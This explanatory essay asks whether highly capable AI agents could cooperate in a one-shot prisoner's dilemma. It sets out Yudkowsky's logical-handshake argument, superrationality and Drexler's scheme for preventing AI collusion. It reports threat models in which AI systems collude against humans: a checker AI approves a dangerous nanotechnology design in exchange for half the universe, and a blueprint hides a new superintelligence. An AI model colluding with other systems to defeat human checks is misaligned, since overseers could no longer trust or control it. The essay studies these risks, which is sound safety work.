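# Can highly intelligent AI agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma? The logical-handshake argument and its critics

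## Why do rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain the game to psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

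The prisoner's dilemma has become important to people who think about advanced AI. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, expect AI systems to interact increasingly often and with higher stakes. Some writers argue that sufficiently capable agents would cooperate even if they met only once. This contradicts the standard result that rational players defect, which is harder to avoid than it looks.

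Here are the payoffs. Row's comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting earns Row one point more in both cases. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a player more points whatever the other player does. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Column. Both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

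Row does better by defecting even when it is unsure what Column will do. If Column cooperates with probability p, Row can expect 3p − 1 points from cooperating and 3p from defecting, so defecting is better by one point for any p. Row doesn't need to know whether Column is rational, or even what Column wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

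Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either gains a point by switching to defection. If only one defects, the other gains a point by defecting too. If both defect, either loses by switching alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, observed that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy, so letting the players randomise adds no other equilibrium. The second of the paper's small examples is a prisoner's dilemma, though Nash gave it no special comment.

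The result is uncomfortable by a different standard, *Pareto efficiency*. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Three of the four outcomes are Pareto-efficient, including the two lopsided ones, since any move away from 3, −1 hurts the player who gets the 3. Mutual defection, where the players end up, is the only outcome that isn't.

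### What the result assumes

Anyone who thinks that rational players should cooperate here has to give up at least one of four assumptions:

- The players meet once. Neither expects to deal with the other again, or with anyone who will hear what happened.
- Nobody can enforce a deal. The players may promise whatever they like, but breaking the promise costs nothing. Nash set such games apart from "cooperative" ones, in which an umpire holds the players to their agreements.
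- The players choose independently, or as Nash put it, "without collaboration or communication".
- The payoffs already count everything each player cares about, including any concern for the other.

Game theorists often call the choices simultaneous, which is a little misleading because the players can choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that settle their marketing plans months apart. Their choices count as simultaneous as long as neither firm knows what the other has committed to.

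Rational players would still defect if one could see the other's move before choosing. David Hume described this case two centuries before Flood and Dresher, with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer with the later crop expects no help in return the next day, so he doesn't help with the earlier one, and both lose their harvests. With the payoffs above, a Column who has seen Row cooperate still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Row expects Column to defect even if Row cooperates, so Row defects.

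### The true prisoner's dilemma

The assumption people most easily get wrong is that the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. So if Row cared about Column's points more than a third as much as its own, it would do better to cooperate, whatever Column did. If both players cared that much, payoffs that included their sympathy would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma.

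*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) called the usual prison story "fake" because most people don't really prefer going free while an accomplice serves three years, and telling them to pretend to be selfish doesn't make them so. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, proposed a replacement in which the other player is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that values only the number of paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure, but the substance can also be used to make paperclips. Humanity and the paperclip maximiser must work together to produce it, and each then gets one chance to grab an extra share, which destroys some of the total. They have never met before and never will again.

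| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Hardly anyone feels drawn to cooperate here out of kindness. It seems wrong to give up a billion lives so that something that feels neither pleasure nor pain can have two paperclips, and defecting seems right even if the other side cooperates. But each side ranks the outcomes as in any prisoner's dilemma. If both sides reason this way, humanity saves one billion people when it could have saved two.

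One commenter objected that game theory courses already teach students that the payoffs sum up everything a player cares about, and the students misunderstand it anyway. Yudkowsky replied that telling them does little good until they have an example in which it is true. That seems fair, and the example could also describe real AI systems. People may cooperate in laboratory games because they feel sympathy or have a sense of fairness, but nobody can count on an AI system having either. If two agents with unrelated goals are going to cooperate in a single play, they need a reason other than goodwill.

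### Repetition, reputation and contracts

People do cooperate in situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas, and the usual explanation is that they expect to meet again. Suppose the players repeat the game with no fixed end, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. (γ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round.) Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − γ). A player who defects at the start gets 3 in that round and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when 2/(1 − γ) is at least 3, which means γ is at least 1/3. The players can be just as selfish as in the one-shot game, because they cooperate only to keep their later payoffs.

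Repeating the game no longer gives players a reason to cooperate if both know which round is the last. They will defect in that round, since nothing comes after it. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

Reputation works much as repetition does, except that the punishment comes from later partners who can look up a player's record. Contracts change the payoffs more directly. Suppose a court will make a lone defector pay its victim 2 points, so that both players end up with 1 point when only one defects. Cooperation is then the dominant choice, because Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting against a defector.

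*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gathers these results into one theorem. It covers any game with an equilibrium that every player likes less than some other outcome. The players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium if they can sign contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan they all know. Repetition and detailed enough records of past play also make this possible, provided that another round is likely enough. None of this guarantees cooperation, since it is still an equilibrium for players to refuse the contract and defect throughout.

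Each of these remedies turns the game into a different one. The one-shot case is hard because it has no later rounds, no audience and no court. Nash made the same distinction when commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, in which the players did not defect in every round. He pointed out that this didn't show that defecting would be irrational in a single play. Some real encounters do happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a nuclear war, which "is fought only once."

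### Coordination games and Chicken

Repetition also creates a new problem, because the repeated game has many equilibria, which divide the gains in different ways, while the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one. Players who aim for different equilibria can end up in none of them. Two other one-shot games illustrate this problem.

The fifth example in Nash's paper is a coordination game with two good outcomes:

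| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks A | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| Row picks B | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

(A, A) and (B, B) are both Pareto-efficient equilibria, but Row prefers (B, B) and Column prefers (A, A). If each holds out for its favourite, Row picks B, Column picks A, and both lose. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they should choose. Nash added that tests with real people showed a tendency towards (A, A), possibly because A has the milder worst case for each player, but this tendency doesn't follow from their being rational.

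Chicken is nastier. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each wants the other to swerve. These are the payoffs that Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so neither swerving nor driving on dominates. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and a third in which both randomise. With these payoffs, each driver in the third equilibrium drives on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred.

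In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best choice is the same whatever it believes the other will do, whereas in Chicken it depends on that belief. A driver who can convince the other that it cannot swerve wins, so, as Clifton notes, both drivers have reason to throw their steering wheels out of the window as early and as visibly as they can. If both do it at once, they get −10 each.

### Why better reasoning doesn't help by itself

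Rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting gives each of them a higher payoff whatever the other does. Row would still do better by defecting even with a perfect prediction of Column's choice, so defecting is not a mistake that a cleverer player would correct. *Accounting for the “Tragedy” in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Tilley 1994) describes fully informed, rational players as "condemned to a jointly dispreferred outcome".

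More reasoning can even make things worse. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Humanity wants the quality to be high. So do the agents, nearly: each one's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower level, which they split if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that expects 7 from the other does better with 6, which pays 10. An agent that expects 6 does better with 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each gets 2. (Economists know this game as the Traveler's Dilemma.)

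Two agents that each thought only one step ahead would both pick 6 and get 8 apiece, but they would get only 2 if they followed the reasoning to its end. Learning from experience doesn't help either, because typical learning algorithms based only on the agent's own payoff converge on 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent with human goals, even almost perfectly, is not enough to ensure a good outcome.

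Something similar happens when players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds. Theorists explain cooperation there mostly by assuming that the players can't reason all the way back from the last round, or that they suspect each other of being less than rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this makes cooperation look like the result of a deficiency, when one might have hoped it came from some extra ability.

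Some critics, among them the game theorist Ken Binmore, conclude that a true prisoner's dilemma poses no problem of cooperation, or at least none that anyone could solve, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Given the four assumptions, it is hard to disagree. The most promising objection concerns p, the probability that Column cooperates. Row uses the same value of p in 3p − 1 as in 3p, and so assumes that this probability doesn't depend on Row's own decision. That is reasonable enough for two strangers in separate cells, but less obviously right for two agents that can each work out how the other decides. The claim that highly capable agents would cooperate in a single play depends on that difference.

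## What is the logical-handshake argument?

The case for defecting assumes that p, the probability that Column cooperates, is the same whatever Row chooses. Suppose instead that Column can work out how Row decides, and will cooperate if and only if Row does. Then p is 1 if Row cooperates and 0 if Row defects, so Row gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If Row can work out how Column decides equally well, Column faces the same choice, and both do best to cooperate.

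In a *logical handshake*, two agents cooperate because each can tell, by reasoning about how the other decides, that the other will cooperate if it does. They don't need to exchange messages or sign anything, and they may never meet again. The logical-handshake argument is that sufficiently capable agents could do this, and therefore would. Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, has often stated it briefly, in comments and lists, so readers have to partly reconstruct its premises.

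### Where the argument comes from

Yudkowsky has said that he invented timeless decision theory because of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He doubted that two perfectly rational "hyperintelligent" beings who knew all about each other would have no choice but to defect. He suspected that they would work out "Something Else Which Is Not That", and he tried to find it. Under timeless decision theory, which he and others later reworked as functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it.

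Yudkowsky had the conclusion before he had the theory. That is a respectable way to do research, but his early suspicion isn't evidence of what very capable agents would do. It does explain why he doubts theories that predict such agents will get stuck in an outcome they all dislike. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do.

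The phrase "logical handshakes" comes up in a Twitter exchange between Yudkowsky and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and has sat on OpenAI's board. D'Angelo asked for the strongest arguments against a future in which powerful AI is widely available but a balance of power among the systems keeps things stable and lets governments enforce the law. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human, could do logical handshakes with each other or jointly build new systems that they all trust. He said they would form a "natural coalition that excludes mammals", and humans would have no part in the resulting balance of power.

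D'Angelo compared the AIs to prosecutors and defence lawyers, who share a jargon and deal with each other far more than with the citizens they represent. Yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers couldn't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to, because it would go against their values and leave them worse off. Yudkowsky agreed about the lawyers, but said that building even one AI with such values is the alignment problem, and that a coalition of AIs without those values would have no practical reason to protect anybody.

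D'Angelo questioned what the AIs would want to do once they had cooperated, but he never disputed that they could cooperate. A logical handshake is supposed to work without repeated meetings. Lawyers are an awkward comparison because they meet in court repeatedly, which already explains why they get along.

Yudkowsky (2022) gave a more concrete version of the claim in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" would be for the 20 to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. He concludes that people can't keep such systems in check by playing them off against each other.

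In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs for danger and secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can still commit to giving half the universe to any agent that checks its designs and lets them through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it can gain half the universe by approving a dangerous design, so humans can't rely on it as a safeguard.

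Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, however clever the players are. Yudkowsky's claim of an equilibrium makes sense only if the agents are playing a richer game, in which each one chooses how to respond to the other's reasoning instead of just choosing a move.

*AGI Ruin* also offers a version for readers who distrust unusual decision theories. The designer could hide in its blueprint the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs. This is closer to a contract than a handshake, because the new system enforces the deal. Rejecting the handshake argument therefore doesn't rule out collusion between AIs.

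### How a handshake would work

A more formal version of the argument, from 2024, breaks the handshake into two checks. It assumes that each agent has its own preferences and also some way of ranking outcomes by how good they are for everyone together. First, each agent checks whether the other ranks the joint outcomes the same way. Then each checks whether the other will carry out its part of the top-ranked plan. If both checks succeed, each agent does its part. Otherwise it does something safer, such as playing its part in a reasonably good Nash equilibrium.

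Suppose both agents in a prisoner's dilemma rank outcomes by total points. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Row confirms that Column uses this ranking and will cooperate, Column confirms the same about Row, and each gets 2. If Row finds that Column will defect, Row defects too and gets 0. As long as its checks are accurate, Row never gets −1, the payoff for cooperating while Column defects.

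The checks can also succeed for some agents and not for others. Suppose three players, A, B and C, have two options each. If A and B share a ranking and can verify each other, they can act as one player with four options against C's two. Yudkowsky described this coalition, with humanity as C. If all three pass the checks, no strategic problem remains, though finding the best joint plan may still be an enormous job.

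The checks seem circular, because Row can't finish checking Column without knowing what Column will conclude about Row, and Column has the same problem. Two agents that each waited for the other's answer would wait forever. Programs that search for proofs about each other can avoid this problem because of a theorem of mathematical logic.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument depends on five premises:

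1. **The agents' interests are not exactly opposed.** There must be some outcome that both prefer to the one they reach by defecting.
2. **Each agent can model the other's decision procedure.** It isn't enough to predict the other's move. If all Row knows is that Column will cooperate, Row still gets 3 by defecting. Row has to know how Column's move depends on the way Row decides.
3. **Each agent can make its own choice depend on that model.** An agent that always plays the dominant move will defect however well it understands its partner. A partner that understands this will defect as well.
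4. **The agents settle on the same efficient outcome.** This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only cell of the table that both prefer to mutual defection. In other games, several deals may be better than conflict for both, and each agent may hold out for a different one.
5. **Neither agent gains by cheating undetected or by committing first.** If Column can look like a cooperator and then defect, it gets 3 where an honest Column would get 2. And the staple-maximiser might have done better by committing to share only a tenth of the universe, leaving the checker to take it or get nothing.

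Intelligence would clearly help an agent to model another, but the argument's other premises depend less on it. Whether two agents' interests conflict depends on their goals. A highly intelligent agent could still think it right to play the dominant move, as many decision theorists do. Intelligence also doesn't settle how two agents should divide a gain when each would like more of it, and it may make an agent better at cheating as well as at catching cheats. The claim that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate is therefore much stronger than the claim that they could understand each other.

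### Why humans are left out

Yudkowsky says that humans can't take part in these arrangements because they can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. Suppose that Row is an AI and Column is a human who wants to cooperate if the AI does. The human can't tell what the AI will do, so the human's choice can't depend on it. That makes p fixed again, so the AI defects, even if it understands the human perfectly and bears no ill will.

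Participants in online debates about Yudkowsky's claim have suggested that, in practice, an AI could bind itself never to use a decisive weapon against agents that can confirm the promise by inspecting its code and that have verifiably made the same promise. Other AIs might meet both conditions, but humans could neither verify the AI's promise nor prove that they had made the same one. In a more everyday comparison, police question three suspects separately. Two of them know each other so well that each can guess which alibi the other will invent. The third tells a different story and looks like the liar, although nobody planned to frame him.

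The exclusion doesn't follow quite so directly, because people could delegate. In the 2024 version of the argument, they hand their decisions to programs that can read each other, so nobody has to understand a superintelligence personally. But they would need a program that faithfully acts for them and that other AIs can verify, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build one at that level. He argued that people with that much insight into AIs wouldn't need to set several against each other, since they could bargain with a single AI or just build one they knew would cooperate.

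People also cooperate by trading and signing contracts with partners whose minds they can't read, and AIs that developed inside a human economy might go on obeying its laws. The usual reply is that the AIs could agree on new rules among themselves once they no longer needed people. That may be right, but it depends on a shift in power. While humans can still enforce a contract, the game isn't a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and an AI doesn't have to be readable for the contract to work.

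If some AIs cared about people, the ability to verify each other's goals could even help humanity, because those AIs could find each other and form a coalition of their own. That would require somebody to have already partly solved the alignment problem that Yudkowsky raised with D'Angelo.

Some who accept that AIs would exclude humans from their deals prefer to argue from history. The European powers fought each other repeatedly but still divided most of Africa among themselves, and a local ruler who counted on their rivalry would have made a terrible mistake. Stronger parties that can negotiate quickly and precisely with each other tend to reach deals at the expense of those who can't. But the Europeans had embassies, treaties and centuries of dealings with each other, so their example makes it plausible that AIs would leave humans out of a deal but doesn't support the idea that AIs would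 cooperate in a single encounter.

### Is collusion inevitable?

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that people can prevent AIs from colluding. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) calls arguments that advanced systems will inevitably collude "ill-founded". He proposes using many systems with different training, knowledge and goals, some to propose plans and others to find fault with them. The systems would communicate only through narrow channels, know little about their wider situation, and make each decision with no memory of earlier ones. If collusion requires every system to take part, a single critic that refuses can prevent it.

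Drexler lists single decisions among the conditions that make collusion difficult, as standard game theory would suggest. The handshake argument says that capable agents can cooperate even then, so the two sides disagree about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some of Drexler's other measures would hinder a handshake even if Yudkowsky is right about what ideal agents would do, because an agent can't easily model a partner that is unlike it and about which it has learned almost nothing.

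When Drexler posted an earlier version of this proposal online, Yudkowsky replied with what he called the standard argument against it. If 20 entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris in imagining that you can get them to defect", since they may think of a strategy that you didn't. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach to safety calls for "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He said that some possible set of 20 superintelligences of course includes a defector, just as some possible set would cooperate with humanity too. He cared about which minds today's training methods could produce. He also found it plausible that relatively weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from the stronger ones that would follow.

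Drexler's argument is stronger on logic. He needs only one workable arrangement in which the systems don't collude, and Yudkowsky conceded that such systems are possible. The rest is a judgment about what is likely, and the remark about hubris does little to support that judgment. The two agents in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality game could also both do better by picking 7, but further reasoning only drove them down to 0. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to let anything important depend on the AIs failing to find a way to cooperate, but he doesn't identify a way that would work.

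Another participant in these debates agreed with Drexler about large, carefully designed groups of systems and with Yudkowsky about two players under no constraints. He expected the probability of collusion between two such players to approach 1 as they became more capable. The distinction seems sensible, though he gave no derivation for his claim about two players.

### Are the agents' interests opposed?

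One commenter in the Drexler discussion rejected the argument's first premise. He argued that two agents that want to rebuild the galaxy in different ways both need control of it, and that one will eventually be strong enough to get rid of the other. He concluded that the game between them is strictly zero-sum and any alliance is temporary.

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome (in a zero-sum game, that total is 0). Two players in such a game have nothing to gain by cooperating, because whatever one gains the other loses. A prisoner's dilemma is not constant-sum, because its totals vary. In the table used here, they are 4, 2, 2 and 0. So if the commenter is right, the AIs would never be in a prisoner's dilemma in which they could defect.

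Galaxies are finite, but that doesn't make the game constant-sum. As *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out, the payoffs in a game have to measure what the players value, not resources such as money or power. A pure transfer of resources can be far from zero-sum in value. A second commenter made the point with three outcomes, on the assumption that each agent values controlling the universe at 1 and anything else at 0:

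| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second agent gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total drops in the last row. Suppose the agents are evenly matched and a war has a 20% chance of destroying both. Each then has a 40% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.4 to each. Tossing a coin for the universe is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer the coin.

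For the game to be constant-sum, each agent would have to dislike the other's victory as much as it values its own. Its payoff might be 1 if it wins, −1 if its rival wins and 0 if both die. War, which each agent has a 0.4 chance of winning, is then worth 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. A coin toss for everything is also worth 0, so the agent would be just as happy for both to die as to toss the coin. Few goals produce such preferences. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would object to a rival making staples only because staples use up metal.

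Waste has the same effect as mutual destruction. If a war would destroy neither side but would use up a tenth of all resources, each side can expect 0.45 from fighting and 0.5 from an even split. An agent may also value each extra galaxy less than the one before. If it values a share of the universe at the square root of that share, half the universe is worth about 0.71 to it and an even chance at all or nothing is worth 0.5, so it would rather split than fight even if fighting wasted nothing and carried no risk of mutual destruction.

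The first commenter answered that mutual destruction is very unlikely in the long run, and that the resources lost in a fight over Earth are trivial next to a galaxy. This leaves some gain from cooperating, but it may be too small to justify the risk of being cheated. Suppose that war wastes a fraction w of all resources, so that each side expects (1 − w)/2 from fighting. An agent that agrees to an even split, but faces a probability q that the other will cheat and take everything, expects (1 − q)/2. It should agree only if q is less than w. If war would waste a tenth of the resources, the agent can accept almost a one-in-ten risk of being cheated. If war would waste a thousandth, it has to be more than 99.9% sure of its partner. The commenter was wrong to call the game zero-sum, but it might be close enough that the agents would need near-perfect trust to cooperate.

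His worry about temporary alliances is harder to answer, because an agent that keeps a deal today may be able to break it later with little loss. One possible answer is the mutually trusted system that Yudkowsky mentioned to D'Angelo. Before either side gets too strong, both could hand their resources to a new agent that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. Each side would have to be able to verify what the new agent will do.

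Yudkowsky granted that if two AIs had exactly opposed interests, at least one might have a reason to betray the other, but he said that deliberately creating such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than anyone has. The first commenter thought it mathematically easy, since a minus sign turns "maximise paperclips" into "minimise paperclips". Reversing a formula is easy, but training a system that really has the reversed goal is harder. The two goals would also have to be opposed in every outcome, including the one in which humans switch both systems off.

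## Is reasoning alike enough for two agents to cooperate?

The handshake argument requires each agent to know how the other decides. If two agents reason alike, each can learn this by using itself as a model of the other. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that this is enough for them to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes Howard's restatement of the argument from *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988).

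Row knows that Column is completely rational and in the same situation, and that Column knows the same about Row. Two good students who work on the same sum get the same answer, so Row and Column will make the same choice. This rules out the two cells of the table where they choose differently. Row gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, so Row should cooperate.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. Superrational players are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on it, and so on. To some readers, the argument seemed to imply that one player's choice could magically influence another's. Hofstadter answered with an example of schoolchildren in two distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. When a girl first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39, she changes her belief about what is on the other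 child's paper, but she doesn't imagine that her correction changed the digits there.

Hofstadter also tested the argument by asking twenty friends to each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Any one of the six would have got $39 by defecting instead.

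Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in the repeated game, defected without hesitation. One cooperator had flipped a coin to decide, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal.

Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed the players' rationality more, but the result is still awkward for him. Twenty bright people thought about the same problem and did not all reach the same answer, so anyone who relied on the symmetry lost money.

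The argument itself also has a gap, because it shows only that the two players will make the same choice. Two players who both accept the standard case for defecting also make the same choice, and they get 0 each. To get from "we will do the same" to "so I should cooperate", Row has to treat its own conclusion as settling Column's, and decision theorists disagree about whether that is justified.

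### The twin case

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss the cleanest example. An agent plays against a psychological twin in a separate room. They can't communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. With the payoffs used here, three decision theories treat the case as follows:

| Theory | Choose the act that... | Cooperate | Defect |
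|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | causes the best results | 3p − 1 | 3p |
| Evidential | would be the best news about the results | 2 | 0 |
| Functional | is the best output for the decision procedure, wherever it runs | 2 | 0 |

A causal decision theorist assigns the same probability p to the twin cooperating whichever act Row chooses, because nothing Row does can affect the other room. Row therefore defects, and so does the twin. An evidential decision theorist treats Row's choice as evidence about the twin's, so if Row cooperates, the twin has certainly cooperated too. A functional decision theorist assigns the same probabilities as the evidential theorist, because Row and the twin are running the same procedure.

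Under both evidential and functional decision theory, an agent cooperates with its twin, but the two theories differ on some other correlations. Suppose a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an evidential reasoner avoids smoking because it would be evidence of having the lesion, although some evidential theorists dispute this. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion doesn't run or predict anyone's decision procedure.

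Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly does too, because they compute the same function. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defend functional decision theory as a way to count links that come from computing the same function and ignore coincidental ones.

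Row has to imagine its procedure giving an answer that may be logically impossible, which is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly argues that the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causality, because in a physical model of cause and effect the twin's policy doesn't depend on the agent's. The link between the two agents' choices is stipulated for exact twins, but somebody has to work it out for any other pair.

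### Does correlation give Row any power?

The causal theorist accepts that the twins will make the same choice but still thinks Row should defect. Column's answer is already settled, and a friend who could see it would advise Row to defect in either case. Twins who cooperate do end up richer than twins who defect, but on this view that is only because each was lucky to face a cooperator, and each would have earned one more point by defecting.

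Many philosophers find this convincing. The twin case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers would take both, and about 20% would take only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

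The causal argument seems weak, though, for exact, deterministic copies with identical inputs, because it compares outcomes that cannot happen, such as Row defecting while its copy cooperates. Oesterheld adds that causal reasoners would want to change themselves. If one learned in the evening that someone would copy it overnight and make the copies play each other, it would try to bind itself to cooperate, because that would cause its copies to cooperate. If it learned of the copying only the next morning, it would defect.

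A causal theorist can reply that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how well the agent fares, and that their opponents don't accept this standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a middle way, Wolfgang Spohn's defence of cooperative equilibria, which uses a theory that allows causal links between the agents' decision processes.

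The dispute means that in the handshake argument, similarity helps only agents that already count it as a reason to cooperate, so two identical causal reasoners will still defect.

### How alike do they have to be?

Few agents will meet an exact twin. Suppose that Column makes the same choice as Row with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise. If Row cooperates, it can expect 2q − (1 − q), which is 3q − 1. If it defects, it can expect 3(1 − q). Cooperating is better when

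3q − 1 > 3 − 3q, or q > 2/3.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses an 80% match as an example. With this table's payoffs, Row would then expect 1.4 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define similarity differently. If Row departs from what both players are expected to do, Column makes the same change with probability b and otherwise does as expected. Switching from mutual defection to cooperation has an expected payoff of 3b − 1 for Row, so Row gains by switching if b is above 1/3. Switching from mutual cooperation to defection has an expected payoff of 3(1 − b), which is less than the 2 Row gets from mutual cooperation when b is above 1/3.

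The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 express the same condition. Row loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 3 if Column cooperates. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate if doing so raises the probability that Column cooperates by more than a third. When q is exactly 2/3, cooperating instead of defecting raises that probability from 1/3 to 2/3, a difference of exactly a third.

A high rate of agreement isn't enough to justify cooperating. If Row and Column each cooperate nine times in ten, independently and at random, they make the same choice 82% of the time. But Row's choice carries no information about Column's, so Row should defect.

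### What could justify the number?

Oesterheld first considers near-copies. One may have lost a childhood memory or read the rules in a different font, but their decisions stay strongly correlated as long as the differences don't affect their reasoning. Agents of different design could also share a procedure at a more abstract level, as the calculators do.

Different goals needn't break the link either. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could both use evidential decision theory, each with its own goal as an input. That seems right in principle, but it doesn't give a value for q. Oesterheld doubts there is a simple, general way to calculate such correlations, and he thinks the conditions for superrationality usually don't hold on Earth. He also warns that if Row cooperates only for a particular reason, that is no evidence of how players who don't care about that reason will act,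 so it would be fruitless to cooperate superrationally with nineteen people who make fun of superrationality.

AI systems might be better placed, since many run on the same underlying model. Kundu and colleagues compared five language models on moral dilemmas, personality questions, decision problems and hard exam questions. They scored similarity both by how often the answers agreed and by asking the models to judge it. The scores ranged from 62% to 99%, except for agreement on the exam questions, which was lower. None of these scores estimates q or b, because two models can share a personality profile and still decide independently in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls.

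Learning more about the other player can also destroy the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts players' moves almost perfectly and tells one of them that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. That player's own choice is now almost no evidence about the others' choices, so the evidential case for cooperating disappears. The same happens if the postal worker says that everyone else will cooperate. This is a problem for the view that cooperation increases with intelligence, because a more capable agent may be able to predict its partner's move without considering its own. An updateless agent could still cooperate, because it follows the policy that looked best before it heard the prediction.

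### Should a rational player exploit a weaker one?

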